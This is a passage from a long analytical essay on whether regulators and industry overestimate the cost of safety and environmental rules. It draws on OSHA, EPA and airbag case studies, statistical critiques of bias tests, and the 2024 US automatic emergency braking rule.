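OTA compared different figures and got a similar answer. It treated the $1 billion total predicted by OSHA's technical consultant as the most credible forecast, and estimated that firms had spent between $228 million and $278 million. The forecast was still too high after allowing for a rise in the product's price. A new technology clearly made this requirement much cheaper to meet. The pessimistic figures came from OSHA's own consultant, and OSHA would have chosen a weaker rule if it had accepted the consultant's view of what was feasible.

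The gap between predicted and actual costs looks just as dramatic for cotton dust, but it is harder to interpret. The dust causes lung disease in textile workers, and OSHA predicted that its 1978 standard would cost textile manufacturers $280 million a year. OTA put the actual cost at $83 million. In another retrospective analysis, reported by the economist Viscusi, OSHA had predicted $1.4 billion for equipment and $173 million a year to run it, while the industry spent about $269 million on equipment and $29 million a year to run it.

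Some of the overestimate arose because OSHA had counted too many plants and workers. But the main reason, according to OTA, was that textile firms modernised in the 1980s to compete with foreign producers, and the new machinery made dust easier to control. The firms would presumably have bought much of it without the rule, so OSHA's baseline was wrong. OTA also reports that disabling lung disease fell from 20% of the workforce to about 1%, and attributes the decline to the standard. If modernisation would have removed some of the dust anyway, part of that decline was due to modernisation rather than the standard.

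Harrington and colleagues' other six OSHA cases went wrong, or right, for a variety of reasons.

| Rule | OSHA's prediction | What researchers found later | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, 1972 | About twice the later figure | About $75 million a year | The consultant assumed that workers breathed in more asbestos than they did |
| Coke ovens, 1976 | $91 million for three steel firms | $5–7 million | The firms did not fully comply |
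| Lead, 1978 | $150 million for equipment | $20 million | Firms relied on protective gear and hygiene |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more | Hospitals did more than the rule required |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | Low-formaldehyde materials already existed |
| Powered platforms, 1989 | A saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million | Construction slumped |

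The coke oven rule has by far the largest gap between predicted and actual costs, but it is the weakest evidence that anyone exaggerated, because the actual figure is what three firms spent without fully complying. The lead rule has a similar problem, since in 1994 the air in the plants still contained more lead than the standard allowed. Foundries, by contrast, achieved the formaldehyde rule's intended result at half the predicted cost by using materials that OSHA had overlooked.

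Harrington and colleagues left out vehicle safety, but mention one rule that a reviewer had suggested, the requirement for a high-mounted rear brake light. Its actual cost was about double NHTSA's forecast. GAO's figures, given earlier, also suggest that NHTSA underestimated the cost, but by less.

### How firms surprised the EPA

Many reviews cover the same rules, so adding up their results would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Fraas and colleagues give OMB's 2005 report as an example. It covered 18 EPA rules, relying on a single unpublished study for 13 of them and on the published version of Harrington and colleagues' paper for nine. Only five of the 18 were economically significant, which roughly means they affected the economy by at least $100 million a year. In comments on OMB's comparison of predicted and later figures, the economists Hahn, Litan and Malik urged the office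 to also describe the shortcomings of ex post analysis. An ex post cost is still partly an estimate, because it depends on a baseline.

Fraas and colleagues used a stricter standard of evidence. They started with 52 papers and kept 28 peer-reviewed studies, covering 13 significant EPA rules issued between 1979 and 2010. They focused more on why EPA had been wrong than on how often.

For 10 of the 13 rules, firms complied in ways that EPA hadn't expected. The table lists the causes that Fraas and colleagues identified for differences between predicted and actual compliance methods, prices or costs. Most rules had more than one cause.

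| Cause | Rules affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EPA got the baseline wrong | 8 | It expected petrol to cost nearly twice as much per gallon as ethanol, but their prices stayed close |
| It misjudged new technology | 6 | Water suppliers removed arsenic with an iron-based material that was still in pilot tests when EPA wrote the rule |
| It relied only on engineering models | 4 | Some paper mills switched to products that needed less bleaching |
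| It changed the rule afterwards | 4 | States got more freedom in how they inspected car emissions |
| It ignored the structure of the industry | 3 | Carmakers chose a method for the whole company, not plant by plant |
| It left out the transition | 3 | New crop diseases slowed Californian farmers' move away from a banned fumigant |
| It neglected flexible provisions | 2 | Pulp mills could meet one limit for the whole mill |
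| The studies gave no reason | 9 | Power plants chose a different pollution control from the one EPA expected |

A rule on fumes from car painting shows how several of these causes can combine. EPA knew that changing the paint would be cheaper than installing equipment to clean the fumes, but expected most plants to install the equipment. Carmakers and their suppliers had begun developing cleaner paints before the rule was final. Each company could also negotiate once with its supplier and use the new paint in all its plants. Some plants closed for unrelated reasons, so the rule applied to fewer of them. EPA probably overestimated both the unit cost and the total.

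When firms comply in unexpected ways, the cost isn't always lower than predicted. The engineering estimate for a locomotive rule was based on railways rebuilding most of their long-distance engines to meet the standard over ten years. They rebuilt only 6%, perhaps because they preferred to accept higher running costs. For some types of locomotive, the unit cost was probably higher than EPA had predicted. EPA also expected fuel companies to meet a renewable fuel mandate partly with ethanol made from grasses and farm waste. Producers never made it in large amounts, so the companies turned to biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol, which cost more.

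Fraas and colleagues could tell whether the change in method had raised or lowered costs for only three of the ten rules. It lowered costs for car painting and for some pulp mills, and raised them for renewable fuel. For the other seven, they either couldn't separate the effect of the new method from other changes or didn't know what the method had cost.

Fraas and colleagues also had few results for overall costs. They could judge EPA's estimates of unit cost for six rules, at least for some of the firms affected, and found that EPA had probably overestimated it for four and underestimated it for two. They could judge the total cost for three rules, and found that EPA had probably overestimated it for two and was about right on the third. They declined to conclude that EPA's estimates tend to be too high or too low.

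Two of the three researchers worked at EPA and had written or co-written the underlying studies of car painting, locomotives and the fumigant. The locomotive study relied mainly on a single industry expert, and the car painting study surveyed only nine plants. But the researchers reported both overestimates and underestimates, and working at EPA probably helped the two understand how the agency had made its estimates.

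### What industry predicted

Nearly all these counts are for regulators' estimates. Researchers have compared far fewer industry estimates with actual costs, and the best-known examples may be famous because the estimates were so far off.

One comparison comes from California's standard for low-emission vehicles. In 1990, the state's air regulator predicted that the technology would add $170 to the cost of an average car, and by 1994 it had lowered this to $114. An industry estimate was $788. In 1998, the regulator surveyed the actual cost and found it was $83. The industry's figure was more than nine times the actual cost, while the regulator's second estimate was about 37% too high. However, the regulator did the survey itself. The regulator and a consultant hired by the carmakers also treated indirect costs differently, so part of the gap may come from what each side counted.

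Sulphur dioxide is the most cited example. A 1990 law required American power plants to hold a tradable permit for each ton they emitted. Early estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits sold for $75 in 1997 and about $150 by early 1999. Critics have used this gap to argue that the government overestimates costs, although the $1,500 estimate came from industry. According to work that Harrington and colleagues cite, the fair comparison is between a forecast permit price of $250 and an actual price of about $125.

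A third comparison uses the total cost. EPA had predicted that the first phase would cost $700 million to $1.5 billion a year in 1995 dollars, and two later studies found that it cost $700 million to $900 million a year in 1995 and 1996. The prediction was about right even though permits were cheap, partly because power plants had spent heavily on equipment and had cut emissions by more than the law required, saving the spare permits for later. The programme can therefore be cited as an example of a twentyfold overestimate, a twofold overestimate or a fairly accurate prediction, depending on which figures are compared.

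*Not Too Costly, After All* (2004), a report by the consultant Ruth Ruttenberg for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favours regulation, makes a much stronger claim. It reviews thirty years of American rules and concludes that actual costs had rarely, if ever, reached agencies' predictions and had never reached industry's. The claim about agencies is wrong, since Harrington and colleagues found six rules with unit costs above the regulator's estimate, and the brake light is another. The claim about industry is harder to test, but the brake light may also be an exception to it, since one of the later government figures was well above the carmakers' prediction.

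Ruttenberg's report is more useful on how industry figures get into official estimates. OSHA started its estimate of the formaldehyde rule's cost to foundries from a survey commissioned by the Formaldehyde Institute, a trade body with no members from the foundry industry. OSHA's consultant visited two of an estimated 4,004 foundries. After unions, a carmakers' association and others sent evidence, OSHA changed its assumptions about how many foundries the rule affected, what controls they already had and what the alternatives cost. Its final estimate was still nearly double the cost OTA later found.

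## Whether the comparisons show bias

Simpson's *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) examined ten reviews of past rules, all of which found more overestimates than underestimates. In a British review, for example, five of eight estimates were too high, and in a European one, four of five were at least twice the later cost. The average ratio of estimated to later cost was also usually above one. Simpson, an economist at EPA, nonetheless argued that neither finding proves that regulators' estimates are biased.

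### Averaging ratios

Suppose a requirement is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. The unbiased forecast is 100. If the cost turns out to be 50, the forecast was twice the cost, and if it turns out to be 150, the forecast was two thirds of it. The average of those two ratios is 1.33, so the forecast looks a third too high even though its average error is zero.

This happens because a ratio rises quickly as its denominator gets small. If the actual cost were equally likely to be 1 or 199, the forecast would still be 100, but the average ratio of forecast to actual cost would be just over 50. Simpson thought costs close to zero were realistic because the Office of Technology Assessment had suggested that a couple of workplace rules might even have saved firms money.

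Using a geometric mean, the square root of the two ratios' product, reduces the problem, but the result is still about 1.15 in the first example. Dividing the cost by the forecast gives an average of exactly 1, but only because the cost is the only uncertain quantity in that example. If the cost were always 100 and forecasters said 50 or 150 at random, cost divided by forecast would be the misleading ratio. Real data contain both kinds of error.

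Simpson lists the estimates and later costs of 18 rules. The answer they give depends heavily on how one combines them.

| Summary of the same 18 rules | Result | What it seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Average of estimate ÷ later cost | 1.94 | Estimates were 94% too high |
| Geometric mean of estimate ÷ later cost | 1.27 | Estimates were 27% too high |
| Sum of estimates ÷ sum of later costs | 1.17 | Estimates were 17% too high |
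| Average of later cost ÷ estimate | 1.11 | Rules cost 11% more than estimated |

### Counting overestimates

Counting overestimates and underestimates avoids the trouble with ratios, but one can outnumber the other even if the average error is zero. This happens if costs are skewed, with most requirements turning out fairly cheap and a few very expensive.

Total costs are likely to be skewed because estimators get them by multiplying. Suppose the invented warning sensor could cost $35, $70 or $105 per car, and the requirement could add it to 350,000, 700,000 or 1,050,000 cars, with every combination equally likely. The nine possible totals average $49 million, so an estimate of $49 million is unbiased. But it is too high in five of the nine cases and too low in only three. Simpson uses two quantities that can each take any value from 0 to 1 with equal chance. Their product averages 0.25,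 its median is about 0.187, and about 60% of outcomes lie below the average. (He gives 59.2%, but the exact figure is 59.7%.)

He also simulated a standard economic model in which the cost of a small cut in pollution is proportional to the industry's profit. Under his central assumptions, profit rises with the fourth power of the product's price. A price 10% above expectations therefore raises profit by 46%, while a price 10% below lowers it by only 34%. Again, about 59% of the simulated costs fell below the average.

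Innovation could have a similar effect if engineers usually find a cheap method but occasionally fail badly. The American renewable fuel mandate may be one such failure. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) describes a study of the credits that fuel companies used to comply with the mandate. Credit prices exceeded EPA's cost estimates by as much as 1,400% in 2013 and again in 2014, though speculation probably contributed. A few cases like this can outweigh many modest overestimates, and a small sample may not include any.

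But skew probably explains only part of the counts. Harrington and colleagues found that EPA and OSHA often overestimated how much a rule would change. Skewed totals cannot explain that error, because it occurs before any numbers are multiplied to get a total.

Simpson's example also assumes that the unit cost and the number of units vary independently, which is doubtful if firms avoid expensive devices. Suppose the sensor goes into 1,050,000 cars if it costs $35, but only 350,000 if it costs $105. The total is $36.75 million either way. Even an honest estimator who multiplies the average cost of $70 by the average of 700,000 cars would get a biased estimate of $49 million, which is a third too high.

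### Simpson's regression

Simpson proposed testing for bias with a regression, which fits a straight line to the pairs of estimates and later costs:

later cost = a + b × estimate + error

If the estimates are unbiased in the sense he was testing, a is 0 and b is 1. With costs in billions of dollars, he found that a was −0.092 (standard error 0.132) and b was 0.948 (standard error 0.084). Chance could explain differences this small from 0 and 1, so he could not reject the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased. Many were still far off, with the ratio of estimate to later cost ranging from 0.207 to 11.2, and he suggested that the problem with cost estimates may be more inaccuracy than bias.

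Failing to detect a bias is weak evidence that there isn't one, as he acknowledged in the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015). With only 18 rules, the 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 0.77 to 1.13. If a is zero, the lower end would mean estimates were 30% too high, and the upper end would mean they were 11% too low. The test could therefore easily miss an average overestimate of 25%. An error of that size would raise the estimate for the sensor requirement from $49 million to $61 million, just above its $60 million benefit, so the requirement would fail.

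The result also depends on a few very large items. Eight of the 18 rules are parts of a single Dutch environmental plan, and they account for 87% of the estimated costs. In total, the Dutch estimates were 13% too high, while the other ten were 52% too high. The fitted line is useless for small rules, since it predicts a later cost of about $3 million for a rule estimated at $100 million. Leaving out the largest item, Dutch waste management, lowers b to about 0.71 with a standard error of 0.08, and the test would then reject the hypothesis that b is 1. It is hard to put much trust in a result that depends on one item, though it would be arbitrary to leave that item out and conclude that estimates are biased. Simpson also tried weighting the rules differently, because errors are probably larger for expensive ones, and still could not reject the hypothesis.

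He called the 18 rules a convenience sample. They were the ones for which he could find usable figures, and only one was an EPA rule. Rules with good figures from before and after they took effect may have had unusually careful estimates. The figures also measure different things. For example, the $1 billion for vinyl chloride is a total, while the $280 million for cotton dust is a yearly cost.

Simpson left out industry's estimates, which is the most important limit of his work on the question of exaggeration. He thought it unsurprising that these estimates were too high, given firms' incentives. His regression therefore cannot show whether firms' estimates are biased, let alone deliberately inflated.

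Two later reviews looked at more cases, as he had urged, but did not settle the matter. Morgenstern summarised 34 comparisons covering 24 regulations and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits, but few of the comparisons were about cost. Fraas and colleagues point out that the project studied later costs for only two of its eight EPA rules. They describe the evidence of overestimation in the older reviews as "largely suggestive". In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) still called studies of its rules after they take effect "relatively rare".

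### Requirements that never took effect

When a regulator drops a requirement because of its estimated cost, there is no actual cost to compare with the estimate. Retrospective comparisons therefore leave out the requirements for which the estimate mattered most.

Suppose thirty proposed requirements would each cost $50 million and prevent harm worth $60 million. The estimates are $30 million for ten, $50 million for ten and $70 million for ten, so they are right on average. The regulator adopts the first twenty and drops the others. A researcher who later checks the adopted requirements finds an average estimate of $40 million and an actual cost of $50 million, and concludes that estimators tend to underestimate costs.

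Now suppose that firms manage to add $20 million to every estimate. The estimates become $50 million, $70 million and $90 million, and the regulator adopts only the first ten requirements. The researcher finds that every adopted requirement cost exactly as much as estimated, so the estimates look perfect, even though exaggeration stopped ten more requirements that were worth adopting.

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) was a reply to the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, who had argued that persistent cost overruns must be due to deception. It proved that whenever forecasts influence which transport projects planners choose, the winner's curse makes the forecasts for the chosen projects too optimistic on average, even if the forecasts for all candidates are unbiased. To illustrate this, Eliasson and Fosgerau added random errors to the costs and benefits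 of 461 Swedish road and rail projects and chose the 100 that looked best. Plausible errors were enough to make the forecasts for the chosen projects look heavily biased. Eliasson and Fosgerau accepted that deception happens, but showed that overruns alone cannot prove it.

This effect makes adopted rules look underestimated, so it cannot explain why reviewers usually find overestimates. If anything, estimates for all proposals, including those that regulators dropped, were further above the true costs than reviewers found for adopted rules. The effect is stronger the more often cost decides whether a proposal is adopted. It is weak if benefits far exceed costs, or if the law forbids an agency to consider cost when setting a standard.

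Requirements that regulators drop and later restore can create the opposite impression, that estimates are too high. Suppose a regulator drops ten requirements that would each cost $70 million, and the estimates are correct. Fifteen years later, the devices needed for two of them cost half as much, so the regulator restores those two. Their original estimates will then be twice their actual costs, although the estimates were accurate when the regulator relied on them. The other eight would still cost $70 million each, but they won't appear in the comparison because they never took effect.

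Regulators may also weaken a rule that proves expensive, which hides underestimates. When the price of renewable fuel credits rose sharply, EPA announced that it would reduce the required amounts, and the price fell. A researcher who measured costs only after the price fell would have missed much of EPA's underestimate.

Researchers' choice of regulations to study may also skew the comparisons. Hahn and Tetlock, whom Morgenstern quotes, warned that academics may choose regulations likely to yield something publishable. This could favour cases where the estimate was much too high or much too low. Morgenstern's project tried to avoid the problem by studying whole classes of rules, but could not get the data and instead chose among researchers' proposals, partly for their originality. Fraas and colleagues add that studies of power plants dominate the field because government agencies collect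 unusually detailed data on them.

### Where the later figures come from

These comparisons treat the ex post cost as the true cost, but it is often only a better-informed estimate. Firms keep their costs confidential, so researchers seldom observe them directly. Morgenstern thinks later figures will usually be more accurate because researchers have more data by then, but he says this isn't guaranteed, since different people with different abilities and biases do the two studies.

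Some researchers use prices instead. Anderson and Sherwood (2002), as described by Simpson, compared predicted and actual price changes for six fuel rules and eleven vehicle emission standards. EPA usually predicted larger price increases than occurred, but came closer than industry did. This adds to the broader evidence that industry's figures are less accurate than the regulator's. However, price changes can be a poor measure of a rule's cost, because a carmaker can absorb part of the cost for a while or raise prices for unrelated reasons.

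Other researchers compare regulated plants with similar plants that a rule doesn't cover. This gives them a baseline from real behaviour, but the rule can affect both groups if they compete in the same market. For instance, when regulated paper mills raise their prices, unregulated mills may produce more and spend more on equipment.

Many ex post figures come from the firms that opposed the rule. A firm that wants a rule repealed, or wants to discourage the next one, has reason to keep reporting a high cost. Suppose the sensor requirement costs $49 million, but the industry claims $70 million beforehand and again in a survey afterwards. The industry's estimate will look accurate. A firm can also overstate the cost honestly if it replaces old machinery and charges the whole expense to the rule. Poor compliance lowers the ex post figure instead, as it did for the coke oven rule.

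Random mistakes in the later figures can also make estimates look too high. If a rule was expected to cost 100 and did cost 100, but surveys are equally likely to put the cost at 50 or 150, the average ratio of estimate to measured cost is again 1.33. In a regression like Simpson's, such mistakes make the results less precise, so a real bias is harder to detect.

Researchers can avoid relying on firms' own figures by using teardowns or the prices of tradable permits. But a teardown leaves out the cost of disruption in the factory, and a permit price shows the cost of removing the last ton of pollution, which can be much more than the average cost per ton.

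## Airbags: a requirement dropped in 1981 and later restored

Researchers usually cannot check the cost estimates for a requirement that regulators drop. Airbags are a partial exception, because American regulators abandoned a rule in 1981 that carmakers could have met with airbags, and Congress required airbags ten years later. Researchers can compare the estimates from the dispute over the abandoned rule with what airbags cost once carmakers were fitting them to every car.

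The rule required "passive restraints", which protect front-seat occupants without their having to do anything. Few Americans fastened their seat belts at the time. Carmakers could fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes and cost much less than airbags.

### Why NHTSA dropped the rule

In 1977, the Department of Transportation, of which NHTSA is part, ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints over the 1982 to 1984 model years. It expected airbags in about 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and occupants could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA rescinded the rule that October.

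NHTSA dropped the requirement mainly because of doubts about belt use. It no longer expected the rule to prevent many deaths, and it concluded that compliance costs of about $1 billion were unreasonable for such an uncertain benefit. The car industry's poor finances also played a part, since the new Reagan administration had cited them when it reopened the rule. *NHTSA's Passive Restraints (Airbags) Standards*, a web page from the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group, quotes an undated statement in which General Motors called the requirement a "sharp economic impediment" to the car market's recovery.

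NHTSA dropped the requirement without seriously considering whether to require airbags, so it never rejected them as too expensive. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the rescission was arbitrary because NHTSA should have considered an airbag-only rule if it found automatic belts inadequate. The Court accepted that the agency could weigh costs, but told it to reconsider them together with the benefits.

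High airbag prices may still have contributed indirectly to the requirement being dropped. They gave carmakers a reason to choose belts instead, and the rule looked useless because the belts they chose were detachable.

*The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) reports that Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new passive-restraint rule in 1984, covering 10% of cars in the 1987 model year and all cars by 1990. She agreed to withdraw it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws by April 1989. Dole declined to require airbags, partly because she thought them less cost-effective than automatic belts and partly because she feared a public backlash. In the 1970s, Congress had ended the requirement for another unpopular device, an interlock that stopped a car from starting until the driver buckled up.

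Buyers came to dislike automatic belts, and carmakers found that airbags helped sell cars. Detroit's three big manufacturers sold a little over 400,000 vehicles with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. In December 1991, Congress required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars by September 1997 and in all light trucks a year later.

### One device at many prices

Abeles collected dozens of estimates of how much an airbag system would add to a car's price. He lists several under 1982 that come from the same companies and differ mainly in the assumed number of cars with airbags.

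| Estimator | Nearly all cars have airbags | Fewer cars have airbags |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | $235 | $575 at 787,000 cars, $828 at 200,000 |
| General Motors | $193 | $509 at 750,000 cars, $581 at 400,000 |
| NHTSA | $112 | None listed |

Ford's highest figure is 3.5 times its lowest, and GM's highest is three times its lowest. An association of airbag suppliers published a series of prices that helps explain these differences.

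| Production run | Suppliers' price | Price if each doubling cuts it by 20.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,100 | $1,100 |
| 100,000 | $500 | $507 |
| 500,000 | $280 | $295 |
| 1,000,000 | $240 | $234 |
| 2,000,000 | $185 | $185 |

Increasing the production run from 10,000 units to 2 million takes about 7.6 doublings (log₂ 200). The price falls to 16.8% of its starting level, and 0.168^(1/7.6) is about 0.79, so each doubling cuts the price by about 21%. This resembles the experience curve described earlier, except that it measures doublings of the production run rather than of cumulative output.

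Applying this rate to Ford and GM requires accounting for inflation first, because the figures listed under 1982 don't all seem to date from that year. Abeles also lists 1977 estimates of $332 for Ford, $273 for GM and $158 for the Department of Transportation, all converted to 1982 prices. Each is 1.41 times the corresponding figure listed under 1982 for near-universal installation ($235, $193 and $112), so those figures look like the 1977 estimates before adjustment for inflation. The figures for smaller runs match estimates from 1979, when Ford was using expected 1982 prices and GM 1979 prices.

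In 1982 prices, Ford's range is probably about $332 to $828. GM's is roughly $273 to $770 if its $581 is adjusted in line with US consumer prices. Both gaps are still large, but production volume can account for nearly all of them. Ford sold about 1.35 million cars in 1982. At the suppliers' rate, increasing the production run from 200,000 to 1.35 million would cut the price from $828 to about $436. If suppliers could spread their costs over the whole American market of about eight million cars, the price would fall to about $239. Ford's estimate of $332 lies between these two figures. The same calculation for GM gives $372 for its own sales and $282 for the whole market, which is slightly above its estimate of $273.

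The carmakers' figures were much higher than the suppliers' even at the same production volume. The suppliers' series implies a price of about $400 at 200,000 units, half of Ford's figure. Suppliers had reason to quote low because they wanted the business.

### The automatic belt defence

Carmakers had a reasonable argument for assuming small production runs of airbags, because the rule would let them fit cheap automatic belts in most cars instead. Their 1981 plans were consistent with that assumption, and so were sales under the 1984 rule, which allowed the same choice. Only about 220,000 of the roughly 10 million cars sold in the 1988 model year had a driver's airbag, and European luxury brands made more than half of those.

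Abeles points out that the argument is circular, because airbags were expensive when few cars had them, and their price was the reason few cars would have them. Requiring airbags in every car would have increased production, so a price based on 200,000 cars was a poor guide to the cost of that requirement. Abeles thinks an airbag-only rule from the start would have lowered both the estimates and the actual costs, because suppliers would have had larger production runs and a single technology to improve.

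The small-run price is also a poor guide to the total cost of the rule carmakers opposed. Airbags in 200,000 Fords at $828 each would have cost about $166 million, while airbags in all 1.35 million Fords at $332 each would have cost about $447 million. The carmakers assumed that all other buyers would get the cheaper belts, so the rule would have added far less than $828 to the average car.

### "Outrageous Air Bag Costs"

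Some officials thought the industry's figures were indefensible. In July 1979, A.C. Malliaris, who directed NHTSA's office of vehicle safety standards, sent the agency's head of rulemaking a memo with the subject line "Outrageous Air Bag Costs". Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, released it to the press. The memo included carmakers' confidential figures for what an airbag system would cost them to make and what they said it would cost the buyer.

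| Estimate | Cars | Cost to make | Price to the buyer | Price ÷ cost | Prices of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 1978 | 885,000 | $101 | $268 | 2.7 | 1976 |
| Ford, July 1979 | 787,000 | $213 | $575 | 2.7 | 1982 |
| Ford, July 1979 | 200,000 | $300 | $825 | 2.8 | 1982 |
| GM, November 1978 | 3,500,000 | $96 | $206 | 2.1 | 1982 |
| GM, March 1979 | 750,000 | $195 | $509 | 2.6 | 1979 |
| GM, March 1979 | 400,000 | $221 | $581 | 2.6 | 1979 |

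Ford's price rose by about 26% in real terms in eleven months, from $268 to $575 for a similar number of cars. The first figure is in 1976 prices and the second in 1982 prices. American consumer prices rose by about 70% between those years, which brings $268 to about $455. The second figure is also for a slightly smaller production run, which explains 3 or 4 percentage points of the real increase.

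Even this adjustment is approximate, because in 1979 Ford could only guess what prices would be in 1982. If it expected inflation of 8% a year, which was lower than the actual rate, the earlier estimate becomes about $430 and the real increase is about a third. That increase still needs explaining, but it is much less reason for outrage than a doubling. Ford's engineers may have learned more about the design, or the company may have chosen less favourable assumptions.

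The markups are harder to defend. According to Abeles, NHTSA normally multiplied manufacturing cost by about two in its airbag studies. Doubling Ford's $213 manufacturing cost gives a price of about $426, a quarter less than Ford's figure. GM used a markup of 2.1 for its largest run and 2.6 for the smaller ones. A higher markup on a small run would make sense if the markup had to cover tooling, but Ford's markup hardly changed between runs of 787,000 and 200,000 cars. The memo doesn't explain how either company calculated its markup.

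John DeLorean, a consultant and former GM executive, also criticised GM's methods. GM had offered airbags as an option in the 1974 to 1976 model years, for $225 to $315. It tooled up to make more than 100,000 cars with them and sold just over 10,000. DeLorean argued that the option would have cost about $100 under GM's usual method of calculating costs, and that GM had used a different method because it opposed the regulation. At that sales volume, however, GM lost money on every airbag.

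Abeles concludes that the industry's forecasts tended to be too high, "sometimes intentionally", because companies assumed small production runs and unusual schedules for recovering their investment. The memo supports the criticism of these assumptions, but its title is an official's opinion of the estimates and does not prove what Ford or GM believed.

### What airbags cost in mass production

Tarbet (2004), in *Cost and Weight Added by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, used NHTSA's later teardowns to estimate that two front airbags added $397, in 2002 dollars, to the cost of the average 2001 model-year car. The table compares that figure with the earlier estimates, using Abeles's conversions to 2002 dollars and treating the high-volume estimates as 1977 figures.

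| Estimate | In 2002 dollars | Compared with $397 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, nearly all cars | $592 | 49% too high |
| GM, nearly all cars | $487 | 23% too high |
| Department of Transportation, nearly all cars | $282 | 29% too low |
| Suppliers, 2 million units | $329 | 17% too low |
| Ford, 200,000 cars | $1,476 | 3.7 times as high |

If the high-volume figures were in 1982 prices, Ford's estimate becomes $419, GM's $344 and the government's $200. Ford's would then almost exactly match the later cost, and the government's would be half of it. Whichever price year is used, the carmakers' estimates were much closer to the later cost when they assumed that nearly every car would have airbags.

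A bigger uncertainty is whether the early estimates were for one airbag or two. Abeles marks one government estimate as covering two and describes the highest industry figures as prices for a driver's airbag alone. In the teardowns, the driver's side cost about $180 for a 2000 Ford Taurus and $240 to $251 for two BMWs. If all the estimates were for one airbag, even the government's $282 was too high. Airbags had also changed by then, so the early estimates and the teardown figures were not for quite the same device.

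The teardowns confirm that Ford was right about small runs costing more. In 1988, contractors estimated that a driver's airbag for the Ford Tempo would cost $1,233 at 25,000 cars a year and $390 at 350,000, again in 2002 dollars. The cost fell by about 26% with each doubling of volume, more than the suppliers had predicted. Ford sold only 13,471 cars with airbags in the 1988 model year, and it admitted losing money even at an option price of $815. But its earlier estimate for 200,000 cars, $1,476 in 2002 dollars, was higher than the teardown estimate for a run one-eighth that size, so Ford probably overestimated the cost.

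The suppliers' forecasts were less accurate about where the savings would come from. In 1979, they expected the driver's bag and inflator to become 75% cheaper as production rose from 13,000 to 900,000 units, but they expected the sensors and diagnostic parts to become only 24% cheaper. Sensors later became much cheaper because the technology changed. About 85% of the airbag systems in 1990 models used three or four electromechanical sensors, but by the 1998 model year half used a single electronic sensor.

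Abeles also found that government and advocacy groups often underestimated the cost of airbags. The Department of Transportation's 1977 estimate is an example if it covered two airbags. But elsewhere he calls NHTSA's forecasts reasonably accurate, and says the figures from government, suppliers and insurers were closer to the eventual cost than the carmakers'. Estimates also didn't always favour the estimator's interests. In 1976, an insurance association that favoured airbags published a higher figure than GM's.

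### The benefits were overestimated too

The government also expected airbags to do more good than they did. Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, started with a 1997 model of airbags' cost-effectiveness. The model used real crash data and costs estimated by taking airbag systems apart. They replaced these inputs with the values analysts had used in 1984, and airbags looked more cost-effective than they had with the real data.

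Thompson and colleagues identified three main errors in the 1984 values. Analysts had overestimated both how well airbags prevent death and injury and how many people would be killed or injured without them. They had also underestimated how many people would wear ordinary seat belts. This third error made airbags look more useful than they were, because an airbag adds less protection for someone already wearing a belt.

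Errors like these compound. Suppose an airbag prevents 20% fewer deaths per crash than expected, and there are also 20% fewer crashes in which it could help. The benefit is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the forecast. That raises the ratio of cost to benefit as much as a 56% increase in cost would. Airbags also killed a number of children and small women in low-speed crashes.

Thompson and colleagues still considered airbags a reasonable investment in safety, though they found them less cost-effective than the government had expected in 1984. Airbags did become far cheaper than the industry's highest estimates, but the results complicate the usual story that the industry exaggerated the cost of a device that turned out to be a bargain.

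### The same argument over automatic braking

American carmakers and NHTSA are now in a similar dispute over automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision with cameras or radar and applies the brakes. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and by late 2023 each had put it in at least 95% of its vehicles. Because nearly all of their new vehicles already have the system, most of the cost of a rule comes from improving it.

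The rule NHTSA adopted in May 2024 requires a large improvement. By September 2029, new cars and light trucks must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and must detect pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight. NHTSA estimates the cost at $354 million a year, according to a Reuters report published in French by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. That is about $23 for each of the 15 to 16 million new light vehicles Americans buy a year.

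The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, surveyed its members and reported a cost of $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA rejected these figures in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), its reply to petitions against the rule. The agency said the estimates included head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The rule requires neither, and the two accounted for much of the $4,200 estimate.

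The two sides also disagreed about how many vehicles would need new hardware. NHTSA assumed that 5% would need an extra radar and that most manufacturers could comply by tuning their existing systems. Volkswagen answered that some cars would need different brakes and perhaps infrared cameras to detect pedestrians at night. NHTSA replied that the rule's benefits would far exceed its costs even if half of all vehicles needed a radar and every vehicle needed new software. It also cited a car priced below average that had met the requirements in its tests, although the Alliance noted that the car had failed some runs of the hardest test.

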